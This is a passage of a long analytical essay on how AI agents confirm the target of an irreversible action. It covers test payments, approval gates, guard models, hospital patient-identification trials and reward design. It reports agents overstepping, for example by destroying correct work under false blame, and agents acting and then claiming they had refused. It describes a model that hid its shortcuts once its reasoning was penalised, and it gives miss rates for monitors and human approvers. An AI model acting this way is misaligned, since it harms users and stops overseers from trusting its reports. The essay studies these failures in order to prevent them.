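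In every account, the money went to the person the agent meant to pay. The error was in the amount, so even a perfect name check would have missed it. If the crash explanation is right, checking the wallet's balance and recent transactions just before the transfer would probably have exposed the mistake. A spending limit outside the agent's control would have stopped the transfer whatever the cause. The Council of the EU text requires banks to offer such limits, and if a customer raises one remotely, the increase takes effect only after four hours unless the customer has already changed or opted out of the delay. The bank must also notify the customer of the request immediately, so an agent's owner would have some time to object if the agent tried to raise its own limit.

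Cryptocurrency transfers can also go to the wrong place when the address is correct. In *Authorizing AI Agents on Payment Rails That Don't Forgive*, the newsletter writer fintechpov imagines an agent that pays contractors in USDC, a digital currency pegged to the dollar and available on several separate networks called chains. The agent uses the right address but the wrong chain, where the contractor may have no access to the money. The address is on the approved list, the amount is normal, and a simulation shows that the transfer will succeed. These checks miss the mistake because fully identifying the payee requires the address, the chain and the token.

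The newsletter recommends a test transfer, in which the agent sends a trivial sum first, waits for the recipient to confirm it through a trusted separate channel, and only then sends the rest. If no confirmation comes, the agent stops, having lost perhaps a dollar. Like a simple lookup, a reliable test is worth doing before a large payment unless the agent is almost certain of the destination.

A small test payment is reliable only if it uses the same address, chain and token as the main payment. The payer must also confirm receipt through a channel independent of whoever supplied the address, because a fraudster who supplied it would say the money arrived. fintechpov warns that a test that passes when the real payment would fail is worse than no test, because it creates false confidence.

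In the Lobstar Wilde case, a test transfer might have revealed a software error that multiplied every amount by 1,000, if someone had checked how much arrived. It would not have revealed a forgotten balance, because the right person would have received the right amount. The agent would then have sent everything else.

Criminals also exploit the time between a test payment and the main one. They create an address that begins and ends with the same characters as the real one and send the payer a tiny sum from it, so that it appears in the payer's transaction history. If the payer later copies that address, the main payment goes to the criminal. Payment software can prevent this by storing the address, chain and token that passed the test and reusing them for the main payment, so the agent doesn't have to enter them again.

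## Stopping, asking and approving

A payment agent loses almost nothing by stopping after an unconfirmed test transfer, but in other tasks the loss is often larger. A customer who wants a flight cancelled still needs somebody to cancel it, so an identification rule has to specify what happens after a check fails. The 2003 card gave soldiers one default, which was to contact the next higher commander. An agent can look further, ask the user, escalate to someone with more authority or information, or abstain.

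The right choice depends on who has the missing fact. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent whose user told it to "cancel my job". The agent searched a computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Another lookup could have shown who had started that job. If the user had started two similar jobs, only the user could say which one to cancel. If the job belonged to a colleague, the agent would have needed the colleague's agreement, whatever the user said. If the colleague was asleep, the agent should have left the job running, because deleting a job may lose days of work, while leaving an unwanted one running only wastes some computing time.

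Escalation works only if the approver has the authority that the agent lacks. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) describes a gate that combines the agent's access rights, its owner's rules and the rules of the site where the action takes place, and applies the strictest verdict. A person's approval can satisfy the gate's requirement for review, but it can't extend the agent's access rights. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends that the software normally block the action if the approver doesn't answer.

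### Acting, asking or refusing

An agent can't ask the user about every action, so some check has to select which ones to ask about. Many guards for agents label each proposed action safe or unsafe. *Safety Sentry* (Chen, Hu and Wang, 2026) argues that the "unsafe" label covers both harmful actions, which the agent should refuse, and legitimate ones that need the user's confirmation.

Their guard is a small language model that reviews each tool call before it runs. It reads the user's request, any stored preferences, the agent's earlier steps and the proposed call, then assigns a probability to each of three verdicts: act, ask and refuse. If refusal is the most probable, the guard refuses. Otherwise it calculates:

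*q* = *P*(act) / (*P*(act) + *P*(ask))

The action runs if *q* reaches a threshold that the operator sets. If the probabilities are 0.60 for acting, 0.30 for asking and 0.10 for refusing, *q* is 0.67, so the guard asks at a threshold of 0.68 and acts at 0.50. The operator can make the guard more cautious by raising the threshold, without retraining it, and no threshold can turn a refusal into an action.

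On 1,436 test steps, the guard chose the right verdict 91.0 per cent of the time, compared with 72.7 per cent for the best general-purpose model tested, Claude Opus 4.7. It asked needlessly on about 5 per cent of the actions it should have allowed, and allowed about 5 per cent of those it should have asked about. On an email service that was not in its training data, accuracy fell to 85.4 per cent and needless questions rose to 16.5 per cent. The comparison favours the guard, because it had trained on thousands of steps labelled under the same scheme as the test, and the other models had not. A guard that skips one necessary question in 20 can reduce mistakes, but it is too unreliable to be the last check before a damaging deletion.

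Chen and colleagues' scheme lists five reasons to ask: a missing detail, doubtful authority, a single irreversible action with a large effect, a target that matches several objects, and a state that the agent has assumed but not checked. The last is an odd reason to interrupt a person. For example, an agent about to close a support ticket because it presumes the problem is solved can usually read the ticket first.

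The threshold is also set on how strongly the guard favours acting over asking, not on how likely the agent is to have the right record. Chen and colleagues found that the best-balanced setting was 0.78 for a password store, 0.50 for a database and 0.38 for a ticketing system, which they interpret as riskier services needing more caution. But they chose these values to minimise the sum of the two error rates, which ignores how much harm a mistake would do, so an operator still has to allow for that harm separately.

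Stored preferences let the guard treat users differently, for example by asking a cautious user about changes that a more relaxed user has already approved. On 100 examples, accuracy fell from 87 to 81 per cent when the stored preferences were contradictory or out of date. Even an up-to-date preference only establishes what the agent is allowed to do. A user may be happy for an agent to delete staging volumes, but that doesn't show that a particular volume is a staging volume.

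### A rule in the prompt or a gate outside it

Users can also be wrong about what needs changing. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested what agents do when somebody wrongly blames their finished work for a later fault. In each of 365 tasks, the workspace contained evidence that the work was correct, but the agent could not reach the remote system containing the fact that would refute the accusation. The right response was to leave the work alone and ask for the missing evidence.

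In one task, an infrastructure leader blamed a website's certificate setting for a mismatch. GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged that no replacement certificate existed and that removing the setting would disable the site's encrypted connections, then removed it anyway. Across 14 models, the share of runs that ended in damage ranged from 12.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5 to 60 per cent for MiniMax-M2.7.

Mao and colleagues then tried three remedies on GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3, each running in four different agent programs:

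- The evidence rule is a written instruction to present new, checkable evidence before rolling back, deleting or reversing verified work.
- The irreversible-action gate intercepts the same calls outside the model and holds them until the agent cites such evidence or a user confirms a second time.
- The live-signal gate works the same way, but closes only when a monitor sees signs that the agent is accepting a false accusation or ignoring evidence.

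| Remedy | Agent at least partly accepted the blame | Agent damaged correct work |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.4% | 41.9% |
| Evidence rule | 17.3% | 13.2% |
| Irreversible-action gate | 23.1% | 11.9% |
| Live-signal gate | 18.5% | 10.8% |

The irreversible-action gate reduced the share of damaging runs by about 72 per cent, and the written rule reduced it by about 69 per cent. Crane's conclusion that written instructions are only advice therefore looks too pessimistic, at least for an instruction that names the evidence required. PocketOS's order never to guess didn't name any evidence. The gate's advantage is that it doesn't depend on the agent's judgement. More agents accepted the blame with the gate than with the rule, but slightly fewer did damage. An operator can use both the gate and the rule.

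These figures can't show how often the rule or the gate would block a repair that the work needed, because every accusation in the benchmark was false. An agent that refused all corrections would have had a perfect score. The instruction that Zhao and colleagues tested on ambiguous records did stop a lot of legitimate work. The live-signal gate may also do worse elsewhere, because it relied on signals from the benchmark itself.

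Human confirmation, the second way through the irreversible-action gate, is also a weakness. An infrastructure leader who wrongly blames a certificate setting will probably confirm that the agent should change it. That confirmation only repeats the leader's belief, so it adds no evidence about the certificate.

### How often people catch a bad command

Users approve 97 per cent of the permission prompts in Claude Code, a coding agent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier engineering post by the company gave the figure as 93 per cent. Most of the commands are probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. To test whether they are, the company paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and, once in each session, replaced the text of a prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers rejected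 it.

The testers also got worse as sessions went on. They rejected about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. In Waghmare and Sufi's replay of recorded runs, the graded scheme would have required about three approvals for every two ordinary tasks, so one operator would reach 50 prompts in about 32 tasks.

Anthropic ran this study while promoting an automatic alternative to the prompts. The testers also had none of their own code at risk, and someone protecting a live customer database might look harder. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful, and real users could do much better than 13.6 per cent and still miss most dangerous commands.

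Claude Code users do reject other requests, including 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents for approval. Some of these rejections must be about taste or design, so they don't show that users would catch a dangerous plan. Plan approval also comes too early to confirm the target's identity. "Delete the old staging volume" may be a sensible plan, but the agent can still pick the wrong volume when it carries it out.

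By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a standing rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. AWS recommends limiting each standing approval to a specific command or resource, and not allowing standing approvals for the riskiest operations.

Anthropic's alternative, auto mode, has a second AI model judge the riskier calls. This classifier blocked 89 per cent of the commands that the testers saw. It did slightly worse in an earlier test, missing 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated a loose remark as consent. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change does not authorise the agent to overwrite the shared history.

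The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's calls but not the results that tools return. This protects it from instructions hidden in those results, but it also means the classifier can't check whether the agent found a job's identifier in a search or made it up. It therefore mainly checks whether an action is authorized. Anthropic has since given it the state of the code repository before the agent runs a command that could discard unsaved changes, which provides some evidence about the target as well. After three blocked calls in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to asking the user. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

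An organisation could also adjust oversight to the agent's record. *Pre-Action Risk-Graded Assurance for Agent Interactions* (Zagarella, 2026) proposes three levels of oversight: the agent acts alone, it prepares the action for a person to confirm, or the software blocks the action until a person authorises it. A single failed check raises the level immediately, and the level falls only after a sustained run of successes. The proposal is not a standard but an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet. It expires on 25 February 2027 and carries a notice that such drafts should be cited only as "work in progress".

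It makes sense for an agent to lose autonomy quickly and regain it slowly when mistakes are serious. But if each failure produces more approval prompts for the same person, the testers' results suggest that the person will catch a smaller share of the bad requests. After a failure, it would be better to require more evidence for each action than more approvals.

### Clicking and retyping

Hospitals have tested approval prompts for a problem very close to the agent's. A doctor with the wrong patient's record open can order a reasonable drug for the wrong person. *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders* (Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues, 2013) reports a randomised trial with 4,028 clinicians and 901,776 ordering sessions. Columbia University's *Our Impact* describes the three groups. One group saw an alert with the patient's name, gender and age, and clicked once to confirm.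 Another had to enter the patient's initials, gender and age before the order screen would open. A control group did neither.

The click reduced the odds of a wrong-patient order by 16 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 2 to 28 per cent), and re-entry reduced them by about 40 per cent (29 to 50 per cent). More than half of the errors remained with either method. Re-entry may have worked better because it made clinicians think about who the patient was, or simply because it slowed them down. It did both, so the trial can't separate these explanations.

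Nobody can observe every wrong-patient order, so the trial used an indirect measure called retract-and-reorder. A computer searches the records for an order that a clinician cancels within ten minutes and then places for a different patient within the next ten. Researchers phoned clinicians soon after 223 such events and confirmed that 170 of them (76 per cent) were wrong-patient orders. Using the measure, they estimated that clinicians in four hospitals placed 5,246 orders for the wrong patient in 2009, whereas voluntary reports had suggested about nine a year at an average hospital.

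Spector, Grauer and colleagues (2026) explain in *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors* that the measure captures only near misses that someone corrected before they reached the patient. It leaves out errors that nobody noticed, which are the ones most likely to do harm. Re-entry may prevent unnoticed errors at the same rate as corrected ones, but the trial doesn't show this.

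Re-entry also takes time. It added 6.6 seconds in Adelman's trial, according to *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department*, and about 4 seconds for experienced users in a later hospital project. In another study in five New York emergency departments, doctors had to wait at least 2.5 seconds and confirm the patient's identity. Wrong-patient orders fell from 2.0 to 1.4 per 1,000, but NEJM Clinician reports that avoiding each error took an hour and a half of doctors' time.

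Some checks avoid this problem by giving clinicians better information. *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record*, a study of about 2.6 million orders, found fewer wrong-patient errors when the record showed the patient's photograph. *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events* (Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues, 2024) found 40 per cent lower odds of a retract-and-reorder event with photographs in a children's hospital system. Neither study assigned photographs at random, so other differences between the patients may explain some of the effect. But a photograph requires no click and can show a doctor that the record belongs to a different person.

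US guidance on patient identification now recommends patient photographs and barcoded wristbands. Weatherford, Grauer and colleagues (2026), in *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification*, warn that staff can defeat a barcode check by scanning a copy of the wristband away from the bed, which confirms that the barcode is valid but not who is in the bed. The guidance also dropped an earlier recommendation to limit doctors to one open record at a time. Studies, including a randomised trial, had found that this limit did not reduce errors, and some staff got around it by using a colleague's login.

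A doctor has to pay some attention to type a patient's initials, but an agent can just copy them. Requiring an agent to re-enter a value is therefore useful only if the value comes from a separate source, such as the user's original request.

### Two people for one match

European law will soon require two people to check some identifications by AI. The rule covers remote biometric identification systems, which compare people's faces or other physical features with a database, often from a distance and without their involvement. Under Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act, as quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, an organisation using such a system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The requirement doesn't apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law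 deems it disproportionate, so two checks may not be required where a wrong match could lead to an arrest.

The rule will apply from 2 December 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that Cooley reports took effect on 27 July 2026, extended the deadlines for high-risk systems.

The word "separately" matters because a second reviewer who sees the first one's answer may just agree. But even independent reviewers help little if neither looks carefully. If two of Anthropic's testers had judged each dangerous command independently, at least one would have caught it only about 25 per cent of the time. Two careful reviewers can also make the same mistake if both compare the same blurred image with the same photograph. The Act's explanatory text allows the system's operator to be one of the two, so the second person may be the only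 one new to the match. An organisation could strengthen the check by giving that person different evidence, such as another camera angle or a record of where the suspected person was at the time.

### What an approver has to add

We can use the hospital and coding results to compare roughly how much each check reduces errors. If approvers allow 97 per cent of safe actions and 86.4 per cent of dangerous ones, the odds that an approved action is dangerous are 0.864/0.97, or 0.89, times the odds before the check. The table repeats this calculation for Anthropic's classifier, using the company's earlier finding that it blocks 0.4 per cent of harmless calls. The hospital figures come directly from the trial.

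| Check | Odds of error, relative to no check | Error rate if 1 action in 10 was wrong before |
|---|---|---|
| Testers approving a command | 0.89 | 9.0% |
| Clinicians clicking to confirm | 0.84 | 8.5% |
| Clinicians re-entering details | 0.60 | 6.3% |
| Anthropic's classifier | 0.11 | 1.2% |

The people, tasks and errors differ, so only the large differences in results are meaningful. The classifier's figure also covers only clearly dangerous commands. The classifier would probably do much worse if an agent with permission to delete a staging volume chose a production volume instead, because it doesn't have access to the record that would show the difference. Still, both kinds of single click failed to prevent most of the errors.

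An approval adds evidence if the approver knows or can see something the agent has not used, and would answer differently if the target were wrong. A customer who says which street they live on and a supplier who confirms a new account when called on the phone number in last year's contract both meet this condition. A manager who sees only the agent's description of the target does not meet it, whatever their rank.

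Suppose Crane had asked the agent to delete a staging volume, and the software had shown him only the volume's uninformative identifier and an approve button. He could have approved the deletion without knowing which environment the volume was in. If the software had instead asked him to name the environment, without showing him the answer, it could have compared his reply with Railway's record and caught the mistake. In fact, Crane had not asked for any deletion, so even a plain approval prompt might have alarmed him, unless he had already approved 50 others that day.

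## Training agents to hold to a threshold

The US Army lawyer Mark Martins argued in *Rules of Engagement for Land Forces* (1994) that soldiers need practice at deciding when to fire more than they need more written rules. He was concerned both about soldiers who fire too late and about soldiers who fire when they shouldn't. In Beirut in 1983, Marine sentries with contradictory orders hesitated as a truck bomb drove at their barracks, and 241 marines and sailors died. In Somalia in 1993, an American soldier shot and killed an unarmed man who was running away. Stricter rules about holding fire might have prevented the killing in Somalia, but they would have made the sentries in Beirut even slower.

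### Practice instead of more rules

According to Martins, the Army treated its rules of engagement like legislation. Lawyers drafted new ones for each mission, officers briefed the troops on them, and courts-martial punished violations. He contrasts this with how the Army teaches a soldier to clear a jammed rifle. An instructor demonstrates the task at full speed, teaches it step by step with a memory aid, watches the soldier do it, and corrects mistakes. The soldier then repeats it in larger exercises until it becomes a habit.

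Martins wanted the same training for decisions about force, based on four standing rules with the initials RAMP:

- Return fire with aimed fire.
- Anticipate attack, but fire first only on clear signs of hostile intent.
- Measure the force used against the threat, if there is time.
- Protect only human life, and property the commander has named, with deadly force.

He stopped at four rules because people can hold only about five to nine items in working memory, and under stress they fall back on familiar patterns. A commander would add to these rules for a particular mission instead of writing a new set.

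Soldiers would practise the rules on scenarios taken from real incidents. Two of the nine he drafted test the same rule, "anticipate attack", but have opposite answers. In one, based on Beirut, a truck circles a car park, speeds up and crashes through the wire around a compound where nearly 300 soldiers are asleep. The guard should load his rifle and shoot the driver. In the other, a soldier gets out of a helicopter and sees a member of the host country's army watching him from behind a machine gun 50 metres away. He should hold fire, because the host country's troops have aimed at Americans in recent days without shooting, and his commander has said that aiming alone is not a clear sign of hostile intent.

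A soldier would need to have learned both aggression, to handle the truck, and caution, to handle the machine-gunner. Martins's proposed test requires a soldier to pass all 12 items, including firing first when hostile intent is clear and holding fire when it is not.

His case rests on theories of learning and a few incidents, which are weaker evidence than a comparison of units trained in different ways. Part of it also doesn't apply to AI agents, because a model can keep a long list of rules in its context and doesn't have to act under fire. But an agent can have a rule available and still break it, as happened at PocketOS, and the prompt line that Zhao and colleagues tested stopped many correct actions along with the wrong ones. Practice on pairs like the truck and the machine gun might teach an agent to tell such cases apart.

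### A reward for acting only above the threshold

Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and software adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The scoring therefore affects how sure the model needs to be before it acts.

Suppose a right action scores 1 point, abstaining scores 0, and a wrong action loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is the threshold the developer wants. If the agent has the right target with probability *p*, its average score from acting is:

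*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

The expected score is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*, so acting scores better than abstaining only above the threshold. At a threshold of 0.9, the penalty is 9 points. An agent that is 95 per cent sure gains half a point on average by acting, and one that is 80 per cent sure loses a point. The penalty equals the ratio of harm to benefit in the earlier cost-ratio threshold, so a developer can set it by estimating how much harm a mistake would do.

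Exams used this kind of scoring long before AI developers did. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a paper from OpenAI, point to Indian entrance exams and older versions of the American SAT, which penalised wrong answers or gave partial credit for leaving a question blank. They propose that AI benchmarks should state the threshold and the penalty in each question. (They give the penalty at a threshold of 0.75 as 2 points, but their formula makes it 3.)

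Most benchmarks reward guessing instead. Of the ten popular ones that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine mark answers simply as right or wrong, so a guess can gain a point but never lose one. A request for clarification scores the same as a wrong answer. One of the nine is SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can repair software. Training a coding agent to raise such scores teaches it to guess rather than ask.

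### Teaching a model to follow a stated threshold

A developer could state a different threshold in each training question, so that one model learns to answer more or less cautiously as requested. Wu and colleagues tried this with the reward above, but their model's error rate stayed about the same whatever threshold they stated. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He et al., 2026) traces the failure to the training method and presents a way to avoid it.

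The usual method has the model answer each question several times. It subtracts the group's average score from each score, then divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose half the attempts abstain and half are wrong. At a threshold of 0.5 the scores are 0 and −1, and at a threshold of 0.9 they are 0 and −9. Both pairs become +1 and −1, so a penalty of 9 has the same effect on training as a penalty of 1. The size of the penalty matters only when a group contains right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and such groups were rare.

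He and colleagues leave out the division. The largest penalties would then dominate the training, so they also multiply every score by (1 − *t*)<sup>*b*</sup> and gradually raise *b* from 0 to 1. By the end, a right answer at a threshold of 0.9 scores 0.1 and a wrong one loses 0.9. The multiplier is positive and the same for every outcome, so answering still raises the expected score only when *p* exceeds *t*.

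The method worked, though not everywhere. As the stated threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the smaller of the two models increased its abstentions from 19 to 49 per cent of questions. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 68 to 81 per cent, still well short of the target of 90. On competition mathematics, accuracy generally met the target, and most of the answers first replaced by abstentions were wrong.

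The method did much worse on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of obscure factual questions. The larger model's accuracy there averaged 37 percentage points below the target. A model that got every answer wrong would have averaged 45 points below. The larger model abstained more than a similar model without this training, but most of the answers it gave were wrong.

Leading commercial models differ widely in how often they guess on questions they can't answer correctly. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this rate with its AA-Omniscience test. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) gives rates of 4 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon at high reasoning effort and 50 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) gives 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort.

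Suppose two models each know 60 answers out of 100. One that guesses wrongly on 59 per cent of the rest is right 72 per cent of the time when it answers, compared with 97 per cent for one that guesses wrongly on only 4 per cent. The tested models ran at different levels of reasoning effort, and a model that never answered would have a guessing rate of zero, so the figures are not a ranking of quality. But the wide range suggests that advanced models need not guess often. Carbon also guesses more than its predecessor, Argon, although it scores nine points higher on the firm's overall index.

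Picking a storage volume by an unfamiliar identifier is more like recalling an obscure fact than solving a maths problem, because reasoning can't supply the missing record. The thresholds in these experiments are also much lower than a highly damaging deletion needs. He et al. trained with thresholds up to 0.9 and tested up to 0.95. At 0.9998, the penalty for an error would be 4,999 points, and an agent with accuracy near that level would make thousands of attempts for each error it could learn from.

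Other researchers train a model to state its confidence and let separate software decide whether to accept the answer. In one such method, RLCR, a right answer earns one point, and the model loses the squared difference between its stated confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). According to a proof by He and colleagues, this reward is twice the average of the final form of the threshold reward over all thresholds from 0 to 1.

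The tested RLCR model's confidence scores had only one decimal place. A gate set at 0.98 cannot separate a case that deserves 0.97 from one that deserves 0.99 if the agent reports both as 1.0.

### Confidence over a whole task

An agent may take dozens of steps, so its confidence in the next step can be accurate but a poor predictor of how the task will end. In training, Hathidara scored the confidence an agent stated at every step against the outcome of the whole task. He used a proper scoring rule, under which an agent gets its best average score by stating the true probability of success. The training narrowed the gap between confidence and success on simulated household tasks. Earlier researchers had mostly scored a single answer or step.

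An agent's confidence that its task will succeed gives an operator early warning of failure, but an identification rule requires the agent's confidence that it has the right target. A confidence of 0.6 in the task may reflect doubt about the plan, the tools or the target, and only doubt about the target calls for a lookup.

*Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) points out that existing methods typically assess confidence from the final action alone, and proposes using the record of the whole run. At PocketOS, the final delete command was ordinary. The doubtful step was the earlier guess that deleting the volume would affect only staging.

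In a pilot study, *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) found that tools such as web search, which return noisy evidence, systematically made agents overconfident. It addresses this with a training reward that combines accuracy with calibration. A developer who trains an agent to look things up more often therefore also has to train it on poor results, such as a search that returns only one of the two Sophia Silvas.

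### Pairs in which only one version permits action

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 263 pairs of tasks for AI agents in simulated workplaces, similar to Martins's scenarios. The agent should act in one task in each pair, but in the other, a single change to the request, the tools or the records means it should refuse or ask. For instance, a user wants a briefing based on the approved 2024 draft of a policy, but the official register lists the 2025 version as approved.

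An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both versions correctly. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that acts at random can't score more than 25 per cent.

The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5 per cent of the pairs right, and Claude Opus 4.7 got 59.4. On average, the models correctly handled 80.6 per cent of the tasks they should have carried out, but only 59.1 per cent of those they should have declined. They did worst with conflicting evidence, where they got 28 per cent of pairs right. In 74 per cent of the failures where the reason to stop emerged only during the task, the agent went ahead after seeing that reason in a tool result. More lookups would not have prevented those mistakes.

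The models were no more careful when a task would change something. Liu and colleagues looked at the pairs whose permitted version a model had handled correctly. In the other version, models held back 57 per cent of the time if the task involved a change, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and 59 per cent if it only required a report. Some changes are easy to undo, so this is not a direct test of irreversible actions, but a threshold based on harm should have produced a visible difference. In one case, three models tried to transfer 5 million dollars and failed only because the simulated account held too little money.

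In 2.6 per cent of the runs where it should have abstained, the agent acted and then told the user that it had refused. A developer who scored only the final message would reward this behaviour, so the score has to include the log of tool calls.

More capable models were not reliably better at abstaining. Abstention improved by 13 percentage points in newer Claude models and 22 in newer Gemini models, while newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at acting but worse at abstaining. This suggests that restraint depends heavily on what developers train for. The tested models are now several months old, and Zhao and colleagues found that the newest models never acted when a search counted a second matching record.

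AgentAbstain is a test, but its software can generate new pairs automatically, so developers could also train agents on them. They would then need test pairs from another source, because an agent might learn patterns specific to the generator. The quality of the pairs also limits how high a threshold an agent can learn. Three reviewers rated 94 to 98 per cent of a sample as well designed. That is good enough for comparing models, but an agent can't learn to be wrong only once in 5,000 cases when at least one in 50 of its training examples is flawed.

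### Training against destructive actions

OpenAI noticed that its Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive commands when they came across edits the user had made during the job. It therefore trained GPT-5.3-Codex with a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for not reverting them. OpenAI also instructed the model to clarify such conflicts with the user before continuing.

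Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* that OpenAI's score for avoiding destructive actions rose from 66 to 76 to 88 per cent. He welcomes the improvement but notes that the model still failed 12 per cent of the time. The reward also covers only avoiding destructive actions, so a model could earn it by never reverting anything, even when the user asks it to. Training should therefore include users who want their edits undone.

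OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) listed accidental data destruction among the company's baseline safety evaluations. The problem still returned with GPT-5.6, the model that wiped home directories and deleted the wrong virtual machines.

OpenAI reports that the next model, GPT-6 Astra, is significantly less likely to lose data or make unauthorised transactions. In one test, it gave models difficult or impossible tasks to see whether they would exceed their instructions. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards it has in public use, went beyond the authorised target 48 per cent of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. This is strong evidence that GPT-6 Astra stays within its authority, but weaker evidence that it correctly identifies what it is acting on. When a search showed it one matching reservation and hid a second, it still acted on the one it saw. Zhao and colleagues'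 proof implies that no training could make it more careful in that case without also stopping correct actions.

Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had very different rates of destructive behaviour in two tests. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on the model's system card, gives a failure rate of 0.8 per cent on one test, down from 25 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5. In the other, set in Claude Code, Mythos Preview behaved destructively in 18 to 25 per cent of cases, compared with 40 to 48 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. The testers in Claude Code had written the opening of the model's output, which probably made a bad continuation more likely, so the higher rate doesn't predict ordinary use. That test is still relevant because working agents sometimes take over a half-finished job that contains someone else's mistake.

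### Rewards that teach the wrong lesson

Users dislike needless questions, so a developer may want to penalise the agent for asking them. If the agent loses *k* points whenever it stops or asks, acting becomes worthwhile at a confidence of *t* − *k*(1 − *t*) instead of the intended threshold *t*. With an intended threshold of 0.9, the agent will act when it is only 80 per cent sure if the penalty is 1 point, and when it is 40 per cent sure if the penalty is 5 points.

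The charge for asking does less harm if a simulated user answers the question and the agent then finishes the task. If the answer is reliable, asking is worth 1 − *k*, and acting at once is better only when *p* exceeds 1 − *k*(1 − *t*). With the same threshold and a charge of 0.1, that cutoff is 0.99. The charge still discourages pointless questions, but the agent no longer gains by guessing.

Training can also produce an agent that asks about everything. Abstaining never loses points under the threshold reward, so a model that fails most of its early attempts may learn to stop every time. He et al. set the threshold to zero in about a tenth of their training examples, which probably helps keep the model trying because answering is never worse than abstaining in those examples. An agent that has learned to stop every time will also stop on the permitted half of each pair, which makes the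 problem easy to detect. Too many questions also make people less careful. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands as the number of prompts increased.

A gate that relies on stated confidence gives the agent a reason to exaggerate. Suppose the gate lets an agent act at a stated confidence of 0.9, and training rewards each success with a point but does not penalise failure. An agent that is really 70 per cent sure earns nothing by admitting it, but averages 0.7 points if it states 0.9. Adding a penalty for the squared error in its stated confidence would hardly help, because this exaggeration lowers its average score by only 0.04 points. The developer has to penalise the wrong action itself. With a penalty of 9 points, an agent that acts when it is 70 per cent sure loses 2 points on average.

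Practice can also create false expectations. Martins blamed stress for the Vincennes crew's mistake and noted that people under stress see what their experience has prepared them to see. An agent can make a similar mistake without being under stress. If every volume labelled "test" in its training was disposable, it may learn to trust the label and then delete a live database at a company that labels things badly. The practice cases should include mislabelled volumes whose labels the agent could discover were wrong by doing a further lookup.

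Penalising what a model writes while it reasons, such as a remark that it will assume a volume belongs to staging, may stop it mentioning shortcuts without stopping it from taking them. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning as well. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, but that did not mean the model took fewer. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

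Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. OpenAI also wants to preserve its ability to monitor models' reasoning, while developing auditing methods that don't depend on it. An agent punished for writing down its assumption about staging might stop writing it down, and anyone monitoring the agent would lose a useful warning. It is safer to base the reward on the tool log, which shows whether the agent fetched the volume's record before deleting it and whether the record and the command named the same volume.

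## Auditing the threshold

Once an agent handles real accounts, its tool log is also the main evidence of whether it keeps to its threshold. But an ordinary log may show only that the agent closed account 20417 at 10:44. To judge that closure, an auditor has to know which other accounts the agent could have chosen and why it chose this one.

### A record for each irreversible action

Suppose a fictional water company lets an agent close customers' accounts. Daniel Reyes has moved out of 14 Mill Lane and asks the company to close his. Another Daniel Reyes lives at 41 Mill Lane. The record of the closure should have seven entries:

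| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Target requested | Email of 3 March, 10:41: "Please close my account, I have left 14 Mill Lane. Daniel Reyes" |
| Candidates seen | Accounts 20417 (14 Mill Lane) and 31188 (41 Mill Lane); the search counted two matches and returned both |
| Evidence relied on | The address in the email and the amount of the last bill, which the customer supplied at 10:43; the server matched both to account 20417 |
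| Class | R3, because only staff can reopen a closed account |
| Threshold in force | Rule 7: two details from the customer must match exactly one account. The agent's stated confidence was 0.97, which the rule ignores |
| Approver | The customer, who gave the bill amount without seeing it first |
| Outcome | Account 20417 closed at 10:44; a fresh lookup at 10:45 showed it closed and 31188 still open |

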